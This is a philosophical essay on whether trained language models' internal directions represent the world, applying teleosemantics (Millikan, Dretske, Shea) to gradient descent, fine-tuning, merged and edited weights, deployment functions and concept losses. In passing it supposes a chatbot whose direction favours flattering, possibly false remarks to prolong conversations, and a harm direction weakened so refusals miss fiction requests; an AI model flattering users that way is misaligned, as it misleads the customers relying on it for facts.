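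A better reason to accept gradient descent is that a function is meant to explain why something is there, and gradient descent supports that explanation unusually well. The slope for a weight measures how changing that weight would affect the loss. Natural selection is less precise, because an animal survives or dies with all its traits, good and bad. If we know that *a* grew from 0 to 2.2 because the direction matched the next line, a population of rival networks seems to add little to the explanation.

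This reasoning covers only states that training shaped because of their effects. Some directions may be left over from the random starting weights, and others may be side effects of something useful, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. Belinkov stressed that probes can decode properties even from networks with random weights. On the history account, a successful probe of such a network hasn't found a representation.

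Those who deny that gradient descent is selection can appeal instead to Millikan's derived functions. A new item can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism itself has a function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions and that they extend to new traits that appear within an organism's lifetime. A network's states might likewise get functions from the training algorithm. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces these functions back from gradient descent to the people who developed it, and from them to evolution.

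Designers' intentions can explain the function of a watch spring, because a watchmaker knows what the spring does, but nobody planned the recovery direction. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks get no functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. If that is right, the functions come either from training or from a less obvious source, such as the purposes for which people use the whole system, as the paper itself proposes.

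The case for describing gradient descent as selection seems strong for states that are in the network because of their effect on the loss. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that description but rejects the conclusion that language models' states are about the world. Cojocariu says the real question is what the selection is "against".

### Training for true answers

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further to behave as they want, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's state is about something in the world only if selection gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. They give a separate argument for this function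 for each stage of training.

The main argument is about fine-tuning. Suppose developers reward factually accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so an internal state that helps produce accurate answers does so by carrying information about the world. Training preserves the state, or makes it more influential, because it carries that information, so the state acquires the function of carrying it. The state can have this function even if the model doesn't become reliable. If the model invents an answer, a state that failed to track the facts has failed at its function, and we can call this an error about the world.

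Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness can have the same result. Advice is helpful only if it works when someone follows it, and a text is harmful because of what it could lead to. On this view, a harm direction that fine-tuning shaped could stand for harm itself, not just the words that usually accompany it. The argument applies only where developers rewarded the relevant quality. Training a model for accuracy in medicine wouldn't by itself give its states about geology a function.

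The argument from pre-training is more tentative. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so representing the situation can reduce what a model has to learn. Suppose medical notes report recovery in 200 wordings, and recovery makes 30 later phrases more likely. A model that learned to link each wording to each phrase separately would need 6,000 links. It would need only 230 if all the wordings affected one internal state and that state affected all the phrases. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training therefore strongly tends to favour states that track the hidden causes of the text. They also cite a proof that minimising next-word prediction loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text.

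They expect this mainly where strict rules determine the text, as in the board-game models, and much less often in ordinary writing. They add that something similar might happen while a model is running. When a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model may in effect optimise for that task as it processes them, favouring activation patterns that suit the task while its weights stay the same.

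The efficiency argument gives a good reason to expect a state that brings the 200 wordings together, but it doesn't show that training favoured that state because it tracks recovery. In the single-weight calculation, the direction had to match the next line of the file, and the formula didn't include the patient. If recovery and the word "discharged" always go together in the training notes, the slope is the same whichever we use. Fodor raised this difficulty about the frog, arguing that if all the flies in its pond are small, dark, moving things, and all such things there are flies, then snapping at either was equally adaptive. When recovery and the word don't go together, as in the 40 "transferred" files, the slope depends on what the file says.

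Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the traditional worry about finding one exact content as misguided when a theory of content is meant to help scientists explain behaviour. They also distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict text, from an ultimate function that the prediction may serve. The distinction is natural for fine-tuning, since the developers reward something beyond likely text. In pre-training alone, the loss measures only text prediction, so it is harder to see what would make tracking the patient the ultimate function and not just a useful means.

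### Words, beliefs and the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the activations and features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then makes them represent the beliefs people express in the training text and in their labels for the model's outputs.

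Raters' beliefs pose a serious challenge to the argument from fine-tuning. Suppose people rate 100 answers, and in five cases they reward a false answer because they believe it. A state that matched their beliefs would help the model win approval all 100 times, while a state that matched the facts would help only 95 times. Where beliefs and facts differ, fine-tuning favours the beliefs, just as pre-training favours what is written in a patient's file over the patient's actual condition.

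One could reply that the model tracked the facts through the raters' beliefs, just as the frog tracks the fly through the light that reaches its eye. The raters usually believe what is true because they have looked into it, so matching their beliefs was a way to match the facts. But the frog's signal was selected because it led to food, which the light alone could not provide. If approval is the only reward, a model gains nothing from a true answer that the raters reject. The reply works better if the developers' aims count, since they hired the raters to get true answers. Shea allows a system to have functions from design instead of stabilisation, although Hurshman's argument makes it doubtful that such aims give single components their functions.

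The reward can depend on a physical result rather than somebody's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. They think training keeps some of these systems' internal states because the states help the robot choose actions with the right result. If a gripper closes on empty air, it has failed, whatever anybody believes. For a chatbot, a grader that searches the web, like the one Prasad and colleagues used to label claims, improves on unaided opinion, but it still compares text with other text.

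Cojocariu objects that even a reward for accuracy gives a language model only a borrowed connection to the world. A frog that misrepresents a fly goes hungry itself, whereas a language model is trained to produce text that satisfies raters, and the raters are the ones in contact with the world. To illustrate, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use words such as "heavy" and "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model may still suggest stepping outside for fresh air.

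The Mars example doesn't show that the model's states have no worldly content. If we moved a frog to a place where all the small, dark, moving things were poisonous, it would keep snapping at them. On Millikan's theory, its signal would misrepresent them as food, which it could do only if it were still about something. Training a model to meet standards set by people doesn't obviously rule out worldly content either. A handler decides when an explosives-detection dog has done well and rewards it, and we still think the dog detects explosives. Unlike the model, though, the dog can sense them directly. Cojocariu makes this a separate objection, saying that the model's states merely derive from contact with the world, while a fly controls the frog's signal from moment to moment. This disagreement is about whether information that arrives through other people is enough to give a state worldly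 content, and more selection would not resolve it. Cojocariu goes further and holds that an organism's lived experience is what connects it with the world.

What training selects for is easier to settle in a smaller system. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses an algorithm that produces word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that stand in for words. In a talk at Umeå University, Mallory took Word2Vec, an early and widely used method from 2013, as the base case for applying teleosemantics to language models. One version of Word2Vec goes through a text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. If "coffee" often appears near "cup", training changes the vectors so that "coffee" predicts "cup" more strongly.

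Mallory argues that the resulting vectors are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe something and direct what to do about it. A bee's dance, for instance, could be said both to indicate where the nectar is and to direct other bees there. A word's vector describes the contexts in which the word appears. The vectors also meet a condition that Millikan sets for all representations, because a change from one vector to another corresponds to a change in what they describe.

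This supports the view that prediction selects for facts about words, but only for a system much simpler than a modern language model. Word2Vec gives "recovered" the same vector in every text, so the vector can't carry the information that a particular patient has recovered. The activation along the medical direction can carry that information because it varies from note to note. Coelho Mollo and Millière's efficiency argument also doesn't apply to Word2Vec, which lacks the many layers in which representing hidden causes of the text might reduce the computation a model needs.

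*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least when it comes to understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers about medicine don't show whether its states are about patients. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents may be partly alien, because training may favour features of the world that people have no concept for. So the medical direction may stand for neither recovery nor the word "discharged".

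Despite these disagreements, Coelho Mollo and Millière and their critics at the machine-learning conference agree that changing the training objective can change content. Suppose the medical direction came from pre-training and stands for the next line of the file. It is on for one of the 40 patients who recovered and moved to another clinic, but the file reads "transferred", so the direction is in error. The hospital then fine-tunes the model to answer "Has this patient recovered?" and rewards it according to a physical examination. The direction helps with these answers, so training strengthens its influence on them. It may now have the function of tracking recovery. If so, it would be correct when it comes on for the same note, with exactly the same readout as before.

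## Whether history still matters once the weights are fixed

The hospital's fine-tuning changed both the model's weights and its history, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of history. We would need to compare two networks with identical weights but different pasts. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case involving a person.

### Swampman and the random file

In a 1986 address, published in 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson thought Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word.

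Davidson used Swampman to argue that history matters, but most people now use the story to argue the opposite. Their reasoning, as Richmond (2025) describes it in *What really lives in the swamp?*, is that Swampman surely represents things, because it could consider changing careers and answer our questions thoughtfully. Since it has no history of selection, representation can't require one. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) takes a similar view of conscious states, holding that two brains that match molecule for molecule must have the same contents. It contrasts these states with strings of bits, whose meaning depends entirely on whoever decodes them.

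A network's weights are a string of bits, so a random process could in principle write a file that matches the trained medical model exactly. This chance model would produce the same activations and predictions for every note, and every probe, ablation and swap would give the same result. But on the history account, the trained model's direction misrepresents the 50 unrecovered patients with cheerful notes, while the chance model's direction doesn't misrepresent anyone, because it doesn't represent anything. No experiment on the two networks could therefore show which one misrepresents patients.

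The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a related complaint, that historical theories fit badly with scientific practice because they depend on how a system came to be, not just on how it works now.

### Why a history might still be needed

Millikan replies that science needs categories whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what we learn about some of them applies to the rest. Humans are alike because they share ancestors. Swampman is like us only by accident, so it doesn't belong to the category, and neither do its states. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, finds this incomplete. Some generalisations don't depend on ancestry. For example, Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, so we still need a reason to think that generalisations about content do depend on it.

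Richmond suggests using the case instead to find out what our explanations rely on. If a physics laboratory popped into existence in a universe without conscious observers, quantum mechanics would still explain its results, so those explanations don't depend on consciousness. We can test interpretability in the same way by removing the training. "The model expected a discharge because the cheerful wording turned the direction on" explains the chance model's behaviour as well as the trained model's. But we can no longer say that the network has a direction so useful for prediction because the direction lowered the loss, since the chance model got it by luck.

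Shea argues that without a history there is also no success or failure to explain. Two creatures might form by chance. One, Catcher, reaches for moving objects and catches them. The other, Misser, reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. If we judge each creature only by what it reliably does, a catch is a success for Catcher and a failure for Misser. But if an accident then changed Catcher's insides so that it behaved like Misser, its present behaviour wouldn't tell us whether it was failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one.

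The argument also applies to the chance model. Its predictions match the next line of the file unusually well, but nothing has made the next line the model's target. The predictions match other things even better, such as whether a note has the kind of wording that activates the direction.

Shea accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but thinks it would soon acquire some. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a robot that always moves to one spot on the bench, where there is a power source. After the robot has recharged there a few times, its trips to that spot help explain why it is still running. If a fault then sends it somewhere else, it has failed. Landau and Keren think this answer shows that language models could represent things without having evolved. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and argue that training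 already provides the selection that teleosemantics requires.

Neither point applies to the chance model if its weights stay fixed, because it can't learn from feedback and isn't an organism whose behaviour helps it survive. It might still meet Shea's evolutionary condition, which is broad enough to include cultural transmission. If hospitals copied the model because it predicted well, and deleted less accurate ones, its accuracy would help explain why so many copies existed. The direction could then acquire content without any change to the weights.

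Shea also discusses Papineau's reply that our explanations can rely on history because swamp creatures don't occur in the actual world. This is less reassuring for networks, because engineers routinely produce models whose weights don't come from a single, uninterrupted training run, even though nobody will ever find a useful model written by chance.

### Copied, merged and edited weights

A copied model has its weights because training gave them to the original. If training strengthened the direction's influence because the direction matched the next line, that also explains its influence in the copy. Millikan's theory, which was built for inherited traits, extends easily to this case. Dretske's 1988 account fits less well, because it relies on an individual's own learning and the copy has never learned anything. Shea's discussion of imitation suggests how a history account could include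 copies. Someone who picks up a behaviour by watching others may have received no feedback on it, but the behaviour may have been stabilised earlier in the group they learned it from. A history account needs some answer like this, since companies run many copies of the same model, and it would be absurd if only the original's representations had meaning.

Copying part of a network is different. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting activations from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. This shifted Phi-3's output towards the general area of the question Qwen2 had read, such as mathematics or animal anatomy, but the text was often not a correct answer or even on the same topic. The paper describes this as transferring a vehicle without necessarily transferring its content. Millikan's theory would predict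 this problem, because the activation arrives without the later layers that learned to use it.

Merging combines the weights of separately trained models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Suppose two hospitals fine-tune copies of the medical model. The weight that connects the direction to "discharged" is 2.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other. Averaging gives 1.4, so the merged model assigns "discharged" a probability of about 0.80 when the direction is on. Neither training run selected the value 1.4, but the two runs together explain it.

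The histories of a merged model's parents can conflict. Suppose one hospital rewarded its model for predictions that agreed with a physical examination, the other trained its model to flag cheerful notes, and both strengthened the influence of the same direction. If a cheerful note about a patient who hasn't recovered activates that direction in the merged model, this is an error by the first hospital's standard but correct by the second's. Shea allows conflicting functions in one animal, such as a male spider whose mating behaviour helps it reproduce but gets it eaten. But different internal states serve the spider's mating and its survival, whereas the merged model has one direction with two histories. If developers tried several mixtures of the parent models and kept the one that best predicted recovery, that choice would add to the direction's history and might settle what it represents.

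Hand editing comes closest to the accident that changed Catcher. Suppose an engineer mistakenly changes the weight from 2.2 to −2.2. The model now gives "discharged" a probability of 0.1 when the direction is on and 0.9 when it is off, and its average loss rises from 0.33 to about 2.08. On Millikan's theory, the direction still stands for what it did before and the later layers are misusing it, but they would not be misusing it if a random process had written the same file.

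An engineer could also make an edit on purpose, and Shea allows that design can give something a function. But designers' intentions already have content, so Shea doesn't use them to explain where content originally comes from.

### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that the purposes of designers and users determine content, even in trained models. (Etiological functions are those that depend on history.) On this view, an AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only text prediction. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. If a hospital adopted the chance model to predict discharges, the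 model's direction would immediately have the same function as the trained model's.

Hurshman objected that engineers can't give functions to parts they don't understand. The abstract's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals help it last by forming those structures. According to the abstract, forming them is therefore the minerals' function.

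According to the abstract, an account of functions for AI systems should treat them as normative, meaning that a component can malfunction and not merely behave differently. The functions should also allow for misrepresentation and be relevant to what interpretability researchers want to explain.

The demand for normativity is meant to exclude a weaker notion, the role function, which needs neither history nor anyone's intentions. This notion goes back to Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975), which proposed explaining what a system can do by breaking it down into simpler things that its parts can do. A part's function, relative to that explanation, is the capacity cited in the explanation. On an assembly line, for example, a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. Cummins set designers' intentions aside, partly because a thing's real function may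 differ from its intended one, as in his example of complex computers.

Role functions don't determine which outcomes are errors. The direction's function is to separate recovered patients from the others if we're explaining how the medical model predicts discharges, but to respond to cheerful wording if we're explaining how cheerful notes mislead the model. Cummins thinks some explanations are more worthwhile than others, especially those that show how simple parts produce a sophisticated capacity, but this doesn't make either outcome a failure. Cummins also requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so a part that can't perform it seems to have no function, rather than a function it fails to perform.

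Conley (2023) argues in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* that something with a role function can malfunction. A failing heart may be able to pump efficiently only with medication, so the circulation then depends on the medication too. Similarly, the medical direction can separate recovered patients from others when doctors write plainly but not when they write cheerfully, so the quality of the model's predictions depends on how they write. We can call this a malfunction if the direction ought to work on cheerful notes. But Conley's account requires a set of normal circumstances, and the direction's role doesn't determine whether those include cheerful notes.

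A deployment function gets its standard of success from the purpose the network is used for. A hospital that wants to predict discharges will count a wrong prediction as a failure. If the direction contributes to those predictions by carrying information about recovery, it misrepresents each of the 50 patients who have cheerful notes but have not recovered.

But this standard may not cover a component that fails completely. A direction that is wrong about 50 patients still contributes to good predictions. If an edit disconnected it from recovery altogether, it would contribute nothing, and by the abstract's definition it would seem to have no function left to fail at. Cummins's account faces the same difficulty. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. After such an edit, though, we could identify that contribution only from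 what the direction used to do, which is part of its history.

According to the abstract, history accounts meet the demands for normativity and misrepresentation but not the demand for explanatory relevance. Researchers want to predict and correct failures in the tasks people use models for now, which may differ from what training rewarded. An experiment that Williams discusses shows how these two standards can conflict. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models. Moving the activations away from the correct coordinates made the models much worse at saying which country a city was in, while moving them towards those coordinates helped only a little.

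Williams objects to scoring the models' answers against the true locations, because training rewarded the models for probable text, which can disagree with geography. For instance, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. On the deployment account, the true locations are the right standard if people use the models to answer questions about geography. Anyone deciding whether to trust the answers needs the same standard, so the abstract's argument is good here. It is weaker for researchers who want to predict how a model will behave in an untried use, since what training rewarded may be a better guide than anyone's current purpose.

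### When the purpose changes

Suppose every note that activates the medical direction is cheerfully worded. A ward uses the model to predict discharges until Friday. On Monday, another department starts using it to find cheerful notes, so that it can teach doctors to write more plainly. The same note about a patient who has not recovered would make the direction wrong on Friday and right on Monday, so the direction's content would have changed over the weekend, while the model was switched off.

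A defender can accept this by saying that content is always relative to a use. In one of Shea's examples, people use a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. The worm gains a function without losing those that evolution gave it. But this defence keeps historical functions alongside new ones, while the abstract proposes that deployment functions replace historical ones in the theory of content for AI systems.

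Using a network for a new purpose doesn't always change the content of its representations. A swindler might use a chatbot to write convincing falsehoods, and a teacher might use it to explain chemistry. Both uses could depend on an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones. That direction would contribute the same thing in both cases, so it would have the same content.

It is harder to deal with cases where people have different purposes for the same model. A company may deploy a chatbot to keep customers talking, while the customers use it to get facts. Suppose a direction is active when a flattering remark would prolong the conversation, whether or not the remark is true. The direction may serve the company's purpose perfectly but the customers' purpose badly. The definition of a deployment function includes designers, deployers and users, but the abstract doesn't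 say whose purpose takes priority. If all their purposes count, we have to specify which one we mean before we can say whether the direction is in error.

Some philosophers will reject the theory because it makes content depend partly on us. Williams notes that Harding is willing to stipulate a network's task, and looks instead to training history for a task that doesn't depend on how people interpret the network. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* examines how a state could have a definite content without an external decoder. Deployment functions can't explain this, because they depend on people's purposes, which already have content. They can still explain why a monitor's false alarm is an error, since the people who installed the monitor had a purpose for it.

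If a representation's content depends on its function in deployment, a concept loss can't change a direction's meaning just by being part of training. Suppose a company uses a model to answer requests safely, and the model's harm direction helps by making it refuse harmful ones. Further training with a concept loss then rewards low readouts from that direction. Afterwards the direction still responds to 980 of every 1,000 harmful requests, but misses the 20 that ask for fiction. If the company still wants the model to refuse those 20, their low readouts are errors, even though the loss rewarded them. A model that reached the same weights by merging, without any concept loss, would make the same 20 errors if it were used the same way.

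If the later layers stopped using the direction, it would no longer contribute to refusals, so on this account it would lose its function in refusing harmful requests, even if its readout still separated harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. It could keep a function if the company also used the readout to alert its staff. The model and the monitor would then form a larger system that people use to detect harm, and the direction would contribute to that system by tracking harm. Permanently switching off the monitor could then remove the direction's content without changing any activations.

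## How a new training loss gives an old direction a new function

On the history account, training with a concept loss matters in itself because it adds to the direction's history of selection. Whether the new selection overrides the old depends on how much of that history counts and on what the new loss selects for.

### Which part of the past counts

Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped animals fly. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) discusses this case and others that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave in 1994. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as organs for sensing it. If the earliest selection fixed a part's function, the function of bones would be to store phosphate. Godfrey-Smith therefore counted only recent selection. On this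 "modern history" theory, a part has the function of doing something if such parts exist now partly because earlier ones were selected for doing it in the recent past.

The modern history theory also deals with organs that have lost their use. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix as a relic that evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, which humans no longer need to digest. If all past selection counted equally, every healthy appendix would be failing at its function. The theory avoids this result by counting only recent selection, so housing those bacteria is no longer the appendix's function.

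By the same reasoning, enough training with a new loss could remove a direction's old function. Godfrey-Smith didn't define "recent", so we can't work out from his theory how many steps that takes. Paul Griffiths, who holds a similar theory, defined the relevant period as one long enough for a useless organ to degenerate, given the mutation rate and population size.

Networks don't change through random mutations, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out. But many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a connection that no longer lowers the loss still degenerates. With a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both ordinary values, the weight of such a connection shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step. It takes about 69,000 steps to lose half its size, and a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps shrinks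 it by only 1%. At this rate, a short run with a concept loss would leave the old function in place unless the new loss itself weakened the connection.

Schwartz thinks it is a mistake to require recent selection for a function. Selection needs variation, and a useful organ may persist because no variants have arisen lately, or because the variants die for some other reason. A mutation that made feathers worse for flying might also cause chicks to die of hypothermia before they tried to fly. When biologists removed the Syk gene from mice to study its role in immune cells, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop. Biologists could therefore hardly ever be confident that recent selection had favoured hearts for pumping, but they can say what hearts are for without that confidence.

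Both situations can arise in fine-tuning. Developers often freeze most of a model's weights and train a small set of added ones, so the frozen weights can't vary. Training may also preserve a weight that feeds the harm direction because that weight helps with grammar.

Schwartz's alternative, the "continuing usefulness" account, requires that selection favoured the part for a certain effect at any time in the past, and that the part has recently made an important contribution by having that effect. Frozen weights therefore keep their functions for as long as they remain useful. A new function could also begin early, since a single training step can modify a direction, but the benefit from one step would rarely count as important.

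In his 1981 book, Dretske instead argued that a state's content is fixed when learning ends. While someone learns the concept of a mouse, for example, an internal state comes to carry information about mice. If a shrew triggers that state after learning ends, the state misrepresents the shrew as a mouse. If pre-training is the learning period, later training can't change what the direction represents. If fine-tuning counts as a new learning period, the content can change again from the first step of fine-tuning. If both belong to one learning period, 1,000 fine-tuning steps after a million pre-training steps make up about 0.1% of it and will seldom affect the content.

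Fodor objected that learning has no sharp end, and that a shrew would also have set off the state during learning if one had turned up. The first objection is weaker for a neural network than for a child, because a training log records the step at which each loss started and stopped. The log doesn't help with the second objection, because the medical model's training notes already included the 50 cheerful ones. By Dretske's standard, then, the direction never carried the information that a patient had recovered, even during learning. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

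### Slow switching

Philosophers of language encountered the question of timing in a thought experiment. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes exactly like water. Putnam held that when someone who grew up there says "water", the word refers to XYZ, even if the speaker knows no chemistry.

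Tyler Burge (1988) and Paul Boghossian (1989) then considered a person who moves from one planet to the other without knowing it. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), secret agents carry Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. On his first morning, "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth, so he is wrong when he calls the contents of his glass water. But he goes on drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who have never known anything else, and in time his word comes to refer to XYZ. The same remark about the same glass is then true, though Oscar has noticed no change.

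In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix contrasts this with quick switching, in which the traveller leaves before their thoughts have had time to change. By analogy, training with a concept loss for a few steps and then returning to the old training would not change a direction's content.

It is hard to say when a slow switch is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the philosopher Jane Heal pointed out that in his first few days on the new planet, Oscar would explain what he meant by "water" with samples from both planets, such as what he had a bath in last week and what is in this glass now. Heal suggested that, on Putnam's theory, the switch happens when samples from the new planet become the standard for what else counts as water.

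For a network, the nearest thing to such samples is the set of examples that correct the direction when its readout is wrong, so whether the new loss supplies such examples matters more than the number of training steps. Oscar's word acquires a new meaning because there is a new liquid for it to refer to. If he had moved to a planet with no liquid, his word might have fallen out of use, but it's hard to see what new meaning it would have acquired.

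The old meaning may also survive alongside the new one. On the interpretation that Burge and Boghossian favour, Oscar keeps his old concept for childhood memories and uses a second one when he orders a drink. Others suggest that his word "water" comes to mean "water or XYZ", or that it has no definite meaning. Similarly, the medical direction might stand for the next line when the model is continuing an ordinary file, as in pre-training, and for recovery when the prompt asks the question the hospital added.

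Burge also noted that somebody who learns about the switches may be unable to tell whether they were thinking of water or of XYZ yesterday without finding out where they were. Similarly, on the history account, a developer can't tell from the activations alone what the direction stood for last month, and has to look up what the model was training on then.

### What each loss responds to

The training log gives the formula for each loss, from which we can work out what the training responded to. The gradient of a loss at an activation h lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of h increases. Training pushes the activation against the gradient, as far as changes to the weights allow.

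Suppose a developer simply wants a readout to be high, and adds −λ(w·h) to the loss. Because w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, a small increase in h₁ changes the new term by −λw₁ times that increase, and the same holds for every other entry. So

gradient of −λ(w·h) at h = −λw

The vector w is the same list of numbers for every input. Training pushes the activation along w whether the input is about a recovered patient, a patient who is still ill, or an unrelated subject such as a soup recipe.

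The readout can rise more for some inputs than for others, because the gradient at a weight also depends on how that weight affects h for each input. These differences come from what the earlier layers already compute. If the developer reversed every entry in the record of who recovered, the new term would have the same effect.

Minimising a harm readout changes only the sign of the gradient. The penalty that Libon and colleagues used, max(0, 1 + z), has gradient w at h while the readout z is above −1, and zero gradient once z falls below −1. The gradient therefore depends on the current readout, but still not on whether the text is harmful.

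A developer who has labels can do something different. Let y be 1 if the concept applies to an input and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a readout into a probability, and the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln σ(z) when y = 1 and −ln(1 − σ(z)) when y = 0. As z rises, the first of these changes at the rate σ(z) − 1 and the second at the rate σ(z). One formula covers both:

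gradient of the labelled loss at h = (σ(w·h) − y)w

Under the new loss, the push depends on the label. Suppose the readout is 2.2 when the direction is on, and σ turns this into 0.9. For a recovered patient with the direction on, the gradient is −0.1w, so training pushes the readout up slightly. For an unrecovered patient with a cheerful note, the gradient is 0.9w, so training pushes the readout down nine times as strongly. There are 450 such recovered patients and 50 such unrecovered ones, so the pushes cancel (450 × 0.1 = 50 × 0.9). Training will separate the two groups if the earlier layers can distinguish them; otherwise, the readout stays where it is.

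The developer can also keep the readout out of reach. A frozen copy of the model, saved before the new training, reads the text that the trained model writes, and the copy's readout serves as a reward. Call the copy's readout r(x) for a text x, and let p(x) be the probability that the trained model writes x. The expected reward is the sum of p(x)r(x) over all possible texts. Changing the trained model's weights changes p but leaves r alone, and since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p,

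gradient of expected reward = Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ln p(x)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the trained model's weights. The trained model's own w·h doesn't appear. Training can reach the direction only through the direction's effect on what the model writes.

That effect can be enough for training to select a direction because it tracks something. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and a direction is on (s = 1) for those and off (s = −1) for harmless ones. The model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−as)), where a is the strength of the direction's connection to refusal. The model loses one point for complying with a harmful request, because the frozen copy scores the resulting text as harmful. It gains one point from a separate reward for helping with a harmless request, and nothing for refusing. At a = 0, increasing a raises the expected reward at a rate of 0.25 for both kinds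 of request, so training strengthens the connection. If the direction were on for every request, the gain on harmful requests and the loss on harmless ones would cancel, and a would stay at zero.

The frozen copy's scores determine what counts as harmful in training. If the copy gives harmful stories a low harm score, the loss doesn't penalize the model for complying with a request for one, and using a direction that flags such requests wouldn't lower the loss.

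### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a child's toy, a closed tube full of balls of several sizes. Shelves inside the tube have holes that get smaller from top to bottom, so shaking it brings the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, to the bottom. Sober says that there is selection of the green balls but selection for being small, because the balls got through the holes due to their size, not their colour.

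Williams relies on a similar distinction between stages of training. The falsehood of a likely answer would never affect pre-training, but when human raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood is part of what causes the model to change.

We can test a concept loss as we tested the toy by painting a ball, this time changing the labels and asking whether training would have gone differently. Suppose a developer maximises the recovery readout, and it rises most for recovered patients because their notes happen to move the earlier layers most. There has been selection of a direction that is highest for recovered patients, but the selection was only for a high readout, because the new term would have had the same effect if those patients had all been ill.

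When a readout is trained on labels, reversing the labels reverses the training, so the training selects for matching the labels. This comes close to selecting for tracking recovery if the labels came from a physical examination, but if a clerk assigned them by skimming the notes, the training selects for agreement with the clerk.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss rewards for accurate answers as a source of functions directed at the world. A labelled readout has one advantage over these rewards, because the label corrects the internal state itself and not just the answer. Its disadvantage is that the loss falls when the readout matches the label even if no later layer uses the readout, and on Millikan's theory a state that nothing uses doesn't represent anything. The developer's loss formula does use the readout, but only during training.

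*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that researchers should look at what training optimised an activation vector for, as well as what the vector does. This is difficult for a direction that emerged in pre-training, because nobody chose its purpose, but much easier for a direction trained with a concept loss, because somebody wrote down the formula for that loss.

### Reports and commands

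The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit (this "direction" is unrelated to w). The detective's list is like a report, which is supposed to match the world, and the shopper's is like a command, which the world is supposed to be made to match.

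Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the bee's dance, both describe a situation and direct behavior. A harm direction that responds to harmful requests and makes the model refuse them could be one of these. It could then go wrong by activating on a harmless request or by failing to produce a refusal.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains the reporting half by proposing that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. In his account, a map is about a territory, and not the reverse, because somebody adjusted the map to fit the territory. Mutual information can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

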